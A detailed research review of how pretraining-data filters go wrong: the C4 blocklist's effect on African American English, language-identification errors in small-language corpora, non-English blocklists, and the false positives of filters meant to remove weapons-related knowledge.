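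The model works well on tweets. Of 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, such as "sumn" for "something", 30 were at least as likely in the African American category as in the others. Grammatical constructions that the model had never been taught also followed the expected pattern. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in the tweets of users with high African American scores as in those of users with high white scores.

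That test used people whose tweets, taken together, scored at least 80%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) applied the same cut-off to each user and warned that the selected tweets might not all come from Black authors. The C4 audit applied the model to individual web pages and assigned each to its highest-scoring category, even if that score was below 50%.

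### What native speakers found

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics or computational linguistics, to read 1,054 C4 documents selected by the model. The speakers looked for any identifiable features of the dialect, and they agreed well (kappa of 0.75).

| Model's score for African American English | Documents in C4 | Share with dialect features, according to speakers |
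|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The speakers found the dialect least often in the documents the model scored highest. They read about 100 documents in each of the highest and lowest bands, so this is unlikely to be chance. Many of the wrongly selected pages were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A model that ignores word order would probably score such a list higher than a real conversation, because a conversation also contains many words that everyone uses. A stricter cut-off therefore doesn't solve the problem on web pages, and in C4 it made the selection worse.

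Even the confirmed documents were often poor examples of the dialect. In the filtered corpus, the speakers thought 51% of them were probably not written by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts from company accounts, such as one that urged readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. When the bands are weighted by size, about two in five of the selected documents contained dialect features, so perhaps one in five was by a native speaker.

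The speakers also noticed varieties other than standard English among the wrongly selected pages, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole. The removal rate for "African American English" therefore partly reflects text in dialects that the model has no category for.

### What this does to the 2021 figures

If only 40% of the documents in the category contain the dialect, the overall removal rate of 37% is an average of two unknown rates, one for the dialect documents and one for the rest:

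0.37 = 0.4 × (rate for dialect documents) + 0.6 × (rate for wrongly classed documents).

| Removal rate of wrongly classed documents | Implied removal rate of dialect documents |
|---|---|
| 8%, as in the whole corpus | 81% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 37% | 37% |
| 60% | 3% |

The true rate could be much higher or much lower than the published one. Deas and colleagues have evidence that it is higher, because the speakers in their study confirmed the dialect more often in removed documents than in those that stayed in C4. This is possible only if the blocklist removed dialect documents at a higher rate than documents wrongly classed as dialect, which rules out the last two rows.

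A separate classifier that detects 17 grammatical features of the dialect gives some further support, as all 17 were less frequent after filtering. The missing "is" in sentences such as "he running" was the most common feature before filtering and far less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that the blocklist may therefore affect speakers differently depending on their region and class. However, the classifier's developers did not design it for web text, which weakens this evidence.

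The speakers also read only documents that scored at least 50%, of which C4 has about 60,000. At least 220,000 of the 280,604 documents in the category scored lower, and nobody has checked how many of those contain the dialect. Nobody has checked how much of the dialect the model misses, either. If 0.1% of the White-aligned documents in C4 were in African American English, that would be about 357,000 documents, more than the whole African American category. The blocklist may remove those documents at a quite different rate, because they evidently use fewer of the words that the model associates with the dialect.

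The C4 audit shows that the blocklist removed pages with a certain vocabulary about five times as often as other pages. The speakers' judgements suggest that, within that group, it removed dialect pages more often than the rest. The audit doesn't give a removal rate for African American English as a whole.

The 32% for Hispanic-aligned English is even harder to interpret. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their model had learned for its Hispanic and Asian categories, and Spanish words had ended up in the Asian category along with other foreign languages. Their own analysis therefore excluded users with more than a small share of either category. Neither C4 audit had Hispanic speakers read the pages.

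### Was the removed dialect text harmful?

The same three speakers also provided the closest thing to a harm label for dialect text. For documents they judged to be human-written and in the dialect, they rated whether the text reinforced a stereotype and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to write. Stereotyped and inappropriate texts were more common in the version of C4 without the blocklist, so the blocklist removed some text that the speakers objected to. In the filtered corpus, they still rated 28.9% of the dialect texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped, and many of these contained blocklisted words with altered spellings or asterisks.

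These percentages depend heavily on who did the rating. Agreement among the speakers was low for appropriateness (kappa 0.19) and no better than chance for stereotypes (−0.02). Rating appropriateness also differs from deciding what to keep in pretraining data. A developer may not want a chatbot to write in African American English but may still want it to understand people who do, which requires examples in the training data.

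Hip-hop lyrics often contain words on the list, but song lyrics seem to explain little of the high removal rate. Deas and colleagues searched for strings of eight tokens that also appear in a large collection of lyrics. They found matches in nearly 15% of the African American English documents without the blocklist and 12% with it. Applied to the document counts above, these percentages mean the blocklist removed about half of the documents with lyrics and 35% of the others. Lyrics could explain more of the removal rate if the search missed most of them, and it would have missed those with censored words or different spellings.

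Dodge and colleagues published both versions of C4, so native speakers could answer much of this question by labelling random samples of removed and kept documents for dialect and harm. A few hundred removed documents would give a rough estimate of precision.

### Sixteen newer filters

Most developers now use classifiers as well as word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web documents from RedPajama-v2, a large collection that developers can filter as they choose. They compared documents that scored at least 80% for African American English with an equal number that scored at least 80% for White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores, which would make those documents more likely to be removed.

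This result is only weak evidence about safety filters. Only one of the 16 filters, the Dolma toxicity classifier, detects harmful text, and the others score quality or identify the language. The test also compared average scores without applying a threshold, so it provides no removal rates. It used documents with dialect scores above 80%, but speakers had confirmed the dialect in less than a third of the C4 documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "African American" documents were lists of keywords and artists' names, which a quality filter should score below ordinary prose.

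The toxicity classifier was among the 13, which fits other evidence. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers trained on five collections of labelled tweets all predicted abuse more often in African American English. But higher scores do not necessarily mean more harm. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), automatic scoring rated a model's continuations of African American English tweets as more toxic than its continuations of white-aligned ones, but human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both. Filters also do not all err in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, found one text filter that flags too many harmless prompts in some dialects and another that misses more of the toxic ones.

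### Do sources matter more than filters?

Deas and colleagues also ran the 16 filters on hip-hop lyrics, tweets and transcripts of recorded conversations, all known to be in African American English or closely related to it. Eleven filters favoured the transcripts over the lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so the team suggested that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of a corpus more than filtering does.

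The African American category made up 0.11% of C4's documents without the blocklist and 0.08% with it, so abandoning the blocklist would still leave the dialect with a tiny share. Quality filtering can have a much larger effect. The category made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb, a large web corpus, but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset that a classifier rated as educational.

These comparisons can't fully separate the effects of sources from those of filters, because C4's other rules had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and neither audit counted dialects before that cut. Before that, C4's developers had dropped every page that a language identifier was less than 99% sure was in English. Blodgett and colleagues had found that language identifiers perform worse on African American English tweets than on tweets associated with white speakers.

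Language identifiers also remove English text from other parts of the world. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied 10.3 million websites and took the site creators' locations from their "about" pages, which avoids guessing a dialect from vocabulary. The identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained translations alongside the English, and on others the software mistook the names of people, places or products for another language. Every identifier still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team accounted for topic and length. However, location doesn't determine dialect, so some of these pages may be in standard English.

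Differences between varieties can also arise without a safety filter. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora. Where the two varieties differ in spelling, the American form accounted for 75% of uses in C4 and 73% in Wikipedia. A blocklist of sexual words should not favor "color" over "colour", and Wikipedia has a similar imbalance without web filters. The most likely cause is that Americans write more of the English text online.

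The source data contains very few pages from some countries. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Many Nigerian sites probably use servers abroad, so Nigeria's true share is likely to be higher.

### Filters and the people a text mentions

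Stranisci and Hardmeier presented a benchmark at the AI conference AAAI in 2026 that measures which people the removed text mentions. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 web crawl and matched the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

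| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
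| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Each of the five safety filters removed more mentions of one group of women, usually Western women, than of any other group. Differences by origin are less consistent. The C4 blocklist removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender, even though it removed far more pages in the African American category. A filter's effect on text about a group can therefore be quite different from its effect on text in that group's dialect.

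As in the dialect audits, nobody labelled the removed sentences for harm. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the safety filters removed, but it was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Some of the gender gap may therefore be pornography that the developer wanted to remove. The numbers for Perspective are also very small, since 0.11% of post-colonial women's mentions is about six per sample.

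The two quality filters removed more mentions of men than of women. They are poor substitutes for a safety filter, because both kept a larger share of the sentences that a safety filter had flagged as harmful than of all sentences. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 90.5% of flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences, and the other kept 69.3% and 55%.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets, and found few attempts to reduce the effect of safety filters on minorities. One exception they name is *Dolma* (2024), whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Most recent reports describe filtering in general terms or not at all, and few developers release the scripts or the filtered data. Outside auditors have therefore had to work mainly with open corpora such as C4, whose text dates from 2019 or earlier.

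## How do web-text filters fail in languages other than English?

A safety filter for Hausa web pages receives only the pages that a language identifier has already labelled as Hausa. The identifier is usually a small, fast classifier that works from short sequences of letters. It can mislabel pages in other languages as Hausa, which puts wrong-language text in the Hausa corpus. It can also discard Hausa pages or send them to another language's corpus. Most audits have measured wrong-language text, and researchers know much less about the pages a language loses.

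### How a small corpus fills up with other languages

A language identifier's precision is the share of pages it labels as a language that really are in that language. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a web of 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. An identifier that recognises 99% of those pages and wrongly assigns only 0.01% of all other pages to the language would collect 9,900 correct pages and about 10 million wrong ones. Its precision would be less than 0.1%. A safety filter's precision also falls when the content it targets is rare.

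Language identifiers make more errors when a language has a close relative. Nigerian Pidgin shares most of its vocabulary with English, so identifiers often confuse the two, and English pages vastly outnumber Pidgin ones.

Caswell and colleagues' language identifiers, which covered up to 1,629 languages, did well on test sets with equal amounts of text per language. But when people who spoke the languages or closely related ones checked sentences from the team's web crawl, they found that for many smaller languages only about 5% were in the right language. Half of the Oromo corpus was English sentences containing "essay" at least three times, because the word's letter sequences are also very common in Oromo. Most of the "Chechen" text was Russian with a space after every letter.

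*FineWeb2* reports that wrong-language text sometimes made up more than 90% of the corpus for a small language related to a large one. Unrelated languages can also contaminate a corpus. Dagbani, which has about a million speakers, ended up with two terabytes of text, mostly English and German. A later rule required each page to contain at least two of the language's most frequent words, but it missed the problem because the word list included English words. The developers had taken the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, which contains many untranslated English articles. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the rule removed more than 99% of the "Dagbani" pages.

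If anyone had measured a safety filter's removal rate on the original Dagbani corpus, the result would mostly have reflected how the filter treats English and German.

### An audit of 205 corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, checked 205 single-language parts of five public datasets by hand. They recruited 51 volunteers who together could read about 70 languages. For each part, the team drew 100 random lines, and one volunteer labelled each as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all, such as a product code or garbled characters. In the three datasets that pair sentences with translations, volunteers could also mark a translation as wrong. The volunteers divided correct lines into natural sentences, short phrases and boilerplate, and separately flagged offensive or pornographic content.

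| Dataset | Parts audited | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by size | Parts with no correct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (translations) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 7 |
| ParaCrawl (translations) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 0 |
| WikiMatrix (translations) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 1 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 0 |

Fifteen of the 205 audited parts contained no correct line in the sample, and 87 were less than half correct. Developers could easily have missed this, because a few large languages dominate any average weighted by size. Eight languages make up 63% of mC4, and their text was almost perfect. When all audited languages are weighted equally, 16% of mC4's lines were in the wrong language. Much of the text labeled as Shona, for example, was Kinyarwanda.

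The figure of 15 in 205 doesn't apply to multilingual corpora in general, because the team deliberately included the smallest parts of each dataset. Also, up to 3.7% of a corpus could be correct even if a sample of 100 lines contained no correct ones. But the team told volunteers to be forgiving, so the true quality may be lower than the table shows. Volunteers who didn't know a language used dictionaries and web searches. On a subset of the data, their judgements of whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time in CCAligned and 98% in OSCAR.

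Kreutzer and colleagues also examined whether data quality affects models. Across 21 languages, the quality of a translation model trained on this kind of data had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the amount of data, and 0.73 with the estimated number of correct sentences. Wrong-language text may therefore explain part of what looks like a shortage of data, although the sample is small and the languages differ in many other ways.

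### What has changed since the audit

Language identifiers now cover far more languages. GlotLID, which *FineWeb2* uses, has labels for 1,880 languages and extra labels for garbled text, which keep such text out of a real language's corpus. Some developers also audit their data before release. For *MADLAD-400*, Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) read 20 documents in each of the 498 languages in their web data and dropped 79 languages, although they spoke few of the languages they checked.

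Language identifiers still make many mistakes on web text. For *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), more than eighty volunteers labeled web pages line by line, producing 373,230 lines in 109 languages. *CommonLID* reports scores for eight identifiers using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 93 on Bible text, but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. An older identifier, CLD2, scored 79.3 on the web lines but covers only 68 of the languages. Large language models did not solve the problem either. On African languages, across all the test sets combined, GPT-5 scored 67 and GlotLID 91, though OpenAI has released stronger models since.

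These scores may still be too high. Speakers of a small language can't read random web pages until one in their language turns up, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing language identifiers to pick the candidates. The test therefore left out any page that all of those identifiers missed. For this reason, some volunteers had almost nothing to label.

### When a language loses its own text

A stricter language filter can remove much of the correct text along with the wrong-language text. Kreutzer and colleagues ran a stronger language identifier over the worst parts of CCAligned. Median precision rose from 14% to 44%, and recall fell by 77.5%. The share of correct sentences rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo, but each language lost half of its correct sentences.

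A word-list filter can be nearly harmless in one language and discard most of the clean text in another. Caswell and colleagues kept only sentences with at least 20% of their words on a list of known words for the language. In the median language, this raised precision from about 5% to 52% and still kept 98% of clean test sentences. In Chuvash, a Turkic language of Russia, the filter kept only 43% of the clean sentences, and precision on the crawl fell from 5% to 3%. A different list, of words common in Chuvash and rare elsewhere online, kept 93% of the clean sentences and raised precision to 22%.

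Many misidentified pages are kept but filed under a larger related language. In *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023), Burchell, Birch and colleagues found that their identifier labelled 1,004 of about 1,010 Yue Chinese test sentences as Traditional Chinese and recognised only three. The labels are part of the problem, because four native speakers could not confidently tell the two apart in formal writing. The identifier also did badly on eight Arabic dialects, with F1 scores from 0.2 for a Yemeni dialect to 49 for Moroccan Arabic.

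A page labelled with the wrong language goes through the wrong safety filter. If a Standard Arabic filter removes a harmless page in Moroccan Arabic, the mistake will count as a Standard Arabic error, if it is recorded.

For many small languages, language identifiers were trained almost entirely on religious texts, and they recognise similar pages best. In *FineWeb2*, 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script get more than half of their documents from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else exists online in these languages, but the identifiers may also miss some of the informal writing that does exist.

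### Cleaning a thousand languages with one pipeline

*FineWeb2* tries to limit both kinds of loss by adapting its rules to each language. GlotLID gives every page a confidence score, and the developers set the cut-off at

max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}},

where the median and the standard deviation σ come from the scores of all pages labelled as that language. An identifier is often less confident about a language with close relatives, even when it is right, so one cut-off for all languages would remove too much of some of them.

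The developers chose this formula by training small models on data filtered at different cut-offs and comparing their benchmark scores. For Arabic, a cut-off of 0.88 removed 5% of the pages. For Swahili, the formula gave 0.3, which removed 64%. The Swahili model scored the same with 50% of the pages removed as with 64%, so we can't tell from the benchmarks whether the extra 14% contained good Swahili.

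After removing duplicates and applying quality rules, the developers used word lists to find text in the wrong language. A word's affinity with a language is its count in reference texts in that language divided by its count in all languages together. Each language's list contained the words with an affinity above 0.85. In about a third of 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the pages contained no listed word, and the developers removed those pages.

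Nigerian Pidgin has few words that English lacks, so its word list was short and the rule removed genuine Pidgin pages. The developers decided to keep a page that failed the rule if its web address contained a clue to the language. For Pidgin, the clues included "pidgin", "naija" and ".ng", Nigeria's national domain. This recovered pages from the BBC's Pidgin service, for example. It may also have let English pages back in, because English-language sites in Nigeria use ".ng" too.

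Native speakers of three other languages each labelled 2,000 random pages to test the word lists and the address rule together:

| Language | In the language before | In the language after | Share of its pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 98% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 89% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. In Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic, most of the remaining text was still in the wrong language. The last column is uncertain for these two languages because 2.1% and 1.8% of 2,000 pages are only about 42 and 35 pages. The 95% intervals run from 84% to 99% for Gilaki and from 74% to 95% for Moroccan Arabic. The test also covers only pages that GlotLID had assigned to each language, so it would not include a Gilaki page labelled as Persian.

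Even after cleaning, the Moroccan Arabic corpus would be hard to use for auditing a safety filter. If the filter removed all pages at the same rate, a sample of 200 removed pages would contain only about eight in Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers would have to identify the language of each page before judging whether it was harmful.

### Removing the outliers

In *DCAD-2000*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) score every document on eight measures and remove those with an unusual combination of values, rather than setting a separate threshold for each measure. The measures are partly modelled on those used for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus from 2022. They include the document's length, its repetition of words and characters, the share of its words that appear on a list of toxic or profane terms, and the language identifier's confidence. Before looking for unusual combinations, they rescale each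 measure by its average and standard deviation.

The filter finds odd documents mainly with Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the documents at random values of the eight numbers and counts how many splits it takes to separate each document from the rest. Odd documents take fewer splits. A document's score is 2^(−h/c(n)), where h is its average number of splits and c(n) is the average expected for n documents. The filter removes documents with high scores. This and the other cleaning removed about 7.7% of the documents.

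The team trained a small model on the resulting data in nine languages. In eight of them, it scored higher than a model trained on data cleaned with fixed thresholds, and in Telugu the two scored the same. But benchmark scores don't measure how many of the removed documents were harmless, or how many the toxic word list helped remove.

Filtering out unusual documents can remove good pages and keep bad ones. If 95% of a corpus is English spam, the few genuine pages could be the outliers. Pornography may look normal in a corpus that contains a lot of it. The method has one advantage over a blocklist, at least if the rescaling is separate for each language. When a toxic word list contains common harmless words, most pages will include a few of them, so an ordinary page won't stand out.

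### Blocklists outside English

Blocklists written for one language are easier to judge, because their developers can see which words have other meanings. *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, was trained on text from which its developer had removed every document containing a word from a list of insults and obscenities. The list includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for "bag", so a recipe calling for a bag of potatoes would be removed. The developer acknowledged the ambiguity but accepted the loss, since the model had already learned from other text and needed only high-quality Dutch. The developer planned to use other measures as well in a later version.

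Kudugunta and colleagues provide the best evidence on word lists for many languages at once. While preparing translated sentence pairs for a translation model, they tried toxicity lists from No Language Left Behind, a Meta project. The filter flags a pair when one side contains a toxic word that has no match on the other. In 40 languages, it flagged more than 3% of the data. The team found a lot of pornography in the flagged Chinese and Korean data. In most of the other languages, the filter had removed sentences with harmless words spelled the same as toxic ones.

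Word lists also wrongly flagged religious text. The Indonesian, Urdu, Tajik, Persian and Norwegian data included translations of the Qur'an, and the lists contained words such as "mercy", "purity" and "kafir", a term for an unbeliever that can also be an insult. Religious writing makes up much of the available text in many small languages, so a list with this flaw could remove a far larger share of their text than of English text.

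The team concluded that the filter was unusable for its purposes in most cases. The team did not report precision or false positive rates by language, but the flag rate alone suggests many errors. If 0.3% of the sentences in a language were toxic and the filter flagged 3%, at least nine in ten flags would be wrong. Shen and colleagues later used lists from the same project for their toxic-word measure, where a single listed word matters less.

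Kudugunta and colleagues found a lot of pornography in their Chinese web pages and wrote their own blocklist to filter it. The blocklist removed 17% of the documents and 56% of the data by file size, so the removed documents were on average about six times as long as the rest. Some pornographic pages may be very long, but long harmless pages are also more likely than short ones to contain a listed string, as with the English C4 blocklist.

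Chinese has no spaces between words, which adds a problem that English mostly lacks. A filter that searches for 性交 ("sexual intercourse") will also find it in 异性交往 ("contact with the opposite sex"), where the two characters belong to different words. Splitting the text into words first would avoid this, but many languages have no software for it. For its own word-based rules, *FineWeb2* splits text in such languages with software made for a related language, such as Italian software for Sicilian. A blocklist that relied on this method could miss listed words or find them where they don't exist. It is unclear how often this happens in practice.

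### Why reading the kept text isn't enough

The developers of mC4 dropped every page that contained a word from a public collection of "bad words". Kreutzer and colleagues therefore read only pages that had passed this blocklist when they audited mC4. Counting all languages equally, they found that 0.36% of the lines were pornographic and 0.06% offensive. These percentages roughly estimate how much harmful text the blocklist missed, but they don't measure how many harmless pages it removed.

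Two very different filters can produce the same result in such an audit. Take a language with 9,900 harmless documents and 100 pornographic ones:

| | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic documents removed | 90 | 95 |
| Harmless documents removed | 100 | 5,000 |
| Pornographic share of kept documents | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 51% |

An auditor who read only the kept documents could not tell these filters apart, however large the sample. Benchmarks might show that a model trained on the second corpus was worse, but not whether this was because the filter had removed harmless text or because the language had little text to begin with.

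Dodge and colleagues could study the English documents that a blocklist removed from C4 because they had a version built without it. Similar material exists for other languages. Kudugunta and colleagues released a noisier version of their dataset along with the strings on their Chinese blocklist, so Chinese speakers could search it for the strings and label a random sample of the matches. *FineWeb2* also released its data as it was before the quality rules and word lists were applied. That version still lacks pages whose addresses were on a list of adult sites, so auditors would have to recover those from Common Crawl.

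## What is known about the errors of filters that remove dangerous knowledge?

Some developers filter pretraining data so that a model knows little about making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and nobody can extract this knowledge later, even by retraining the model. Such filters are prone to false positives because dangerous and harmless texts share a vocabulary. For example, a paper on how a virus becomes more infectious may use many of the same terms as a paper on vaccinating children against it. Researchers have tested these filters almost entirely on English text, and none of the main studies gives error rates by language.

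### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter in detail. The filter's examples of text to remove came from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. The biology part of WMDP comes with 24,453 papers on topics such as modifying viruses, and 66,360 papers on the rest of biology. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, explains that the targeted knowledge stands in for unsafe knowledge but is not unsafe itself. A false positive here is therefore a removed document that falls outside the target topics, and even a correct removal may be an ordinary virology paper.

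The filter works in four steps:

1. A language model read 15,231 of the target papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. It then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk.
2. The team kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, some as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".
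3. The filter searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two.
4. A classifier scores the remaining documents in pieces, from 0 to 1. The filter removes a document if any piece scores above 0.0105.

The team trained its models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of late-stage data with more science and worked tasks. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the 89 million late-stage documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, releasing 47% of the documents the blocklist had caught, or about 3.9 million. The conference version, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), gives the same removal rates.

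If the scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.0105 would imply that missing a target document is about 94 times as bad as wrongly removing another one. The team settled on a value that removed about 5% of the late-stage data, rather than deriving one from how bad each error would be. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 2.02%, so about three in five of the documents removed at the lower threshold scored below 0.5. The team trained a model on data filtered at the higher threshold but left it out of the main tests, so we can't tell how much of the safety gain depends on removing those lower-scoring documents.

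### What the filter achieved

The team tested its models on the WMDP biology questions in a multiple-choice test, where the model sees four possible answers, and in a second test, where it rates each answer separately without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both. For both filtered models in the table, the team filtered the earlier web text with only the blocklist.

| Filter on late-stage data | Documents removed | Target questions, multiple choice | Target questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general benchmarks |
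|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters removed much of the target knowledge, and general performance hardly changed. The 1.8-point gain in the bottom row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of target text, over ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

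The blocklist's extra removals contributed little to safety. Averaged over the two tests of target knowledge, the models scored 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.4% with the classifier added. The team also used the classifier on the earlier web text for another model, which scored 30.5%. Most of the documents that the classifier released were therefore probably harmless, or at least repeated what the model could learn elsewhere.

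The benefit may not carry over to filters for toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn facts about viruses, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost anywhere. If they are right, a false positive rate that is acceptable in a knowledge filter may be too high in a toxicity filter, because the toxicity filter improves safety less.

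### How many removals were mistakes?

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's errors on their training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. They think its false positive rate is probably high. They infer that recall is high from the low scores on the target questions. But the target papers include those the test's developers used to write the questions, so a low score shows only that the filter caught documents on those topics. Estimating recall more broadly would require labelling a sample of the documents the filter kept.

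The team tested the blocklist on about 30,000 labelled documents and found a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) later cited the 44% as the classifier's precision, but it is the blocklist's. The figure also doesn't apply to the training data, because more than a third of the test documents were on target topics.

The classifier's training data gives a better estimate of the blocklist's false positive rate. To make that data more varied, the team had a language model label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had caught. The team reports that the model judged 8,538 of them relevant, so the blocklist's precision on web pages was about 11%. The blocklist removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the earlier web text. At 11% precision, about 31 million of those removals were mistakes, and the false positive rate was about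 7.5%.

This assumes that the 75,000 pages were typical of what the blocklist caught and that the model labelled them correctly. If the model was right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, the blocklist's precision was only about 7%. No similar estimate is possible for the full filter, because nobody has published labels for a sample of the documents it removed.

The team printed some random examples of late-stage documents that the full filter removed. They included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The team judged that most removals from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were false positives, and that non-technical writing about Covid was a common source of error in web pages.

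### Tests on artificial documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to how well it filters. They had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they had language models write some. The harmful documents answered WMDP questions, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

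Their best classifier was a large language model that classified each document according to a written policy. It reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 0.94. Running the large model on the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team used the small one for the first pass and tried the large one as a second step.

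Adding the better classifier made the filter worse. A model trained on the doubly checked data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. Auditors should therefore be wary of high scores on artificial text, particularly in languages where the model that wrote the text is weak.

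With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a significant loss on the harmless tests. The team also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the harmful information it wanted to remove, which suggests good precision. But it didn't report a removal rate or how many documents it read.

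### Text in other languages

The main evidence on other languages is a remark by O'Brien and colleagues about translation exercises. Their late-stage data included 28.6 million documents from FLAN, a collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions, many of them translations. The filter removed one set of English sentences with French translations, including a sentence on drought monitoring in Latin America, Asia and Africa. The team suspects that the classifier handled such tasks badly because it was trained only on English text. With a threshold near 1%, even slight uncertainty about unfamiliar text would be enough for the filter to remove it.

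The blocklist would probably cause the opposite error if a developer used it on a multilingual corpus. Its terms are English, so a French page on how viruses replicate might contain none of them, and the page would then never reach the classifier. Some terms, such as *Aedes albopictus* (a mosquito) and the names of genes and laboratory products, are the same in many languages, so the filter might catch technical papers in French but miss textbooks and lecture notes. In languages with non-Latin scripts, it could miss nearly everything except papers that use Latin names and abbreviations.

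Such misses could also reduce the safety gain in English, if a model can learn a fact from a Russian page and repeat it in English. Translating the blocklist would help but could create new false positives, because a translated term may have an everyday meaning that the English one lacks.

These errors should be easier to test for across languages than the errors of abuse filters, because a virology paper contains much the same information in any language, while insults vary. A developer could translate a few hundred papers that the filter should remove and a few hundred other biology papers, have scientists who speak the language check the translations, and compare how many of each the filter removes. Like other translated tests, this would miss false positives that come from local writing, such as news about a regional outbreak.

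### Damage to neighbouring subjects

False positives in these filters are mostly documents on subjects close to the target, so a general benchmark can easily miss the damage. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured a similar effect when they tried to remove medical knowledge from models with up to a billion parameters. They dropped the documents with the most medical content until they had removed 20% of the corpus, then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to test questions. A higher loss means the model gave the answer a lower probability. In the largest model, the loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, but by only 0.03 on general ones.

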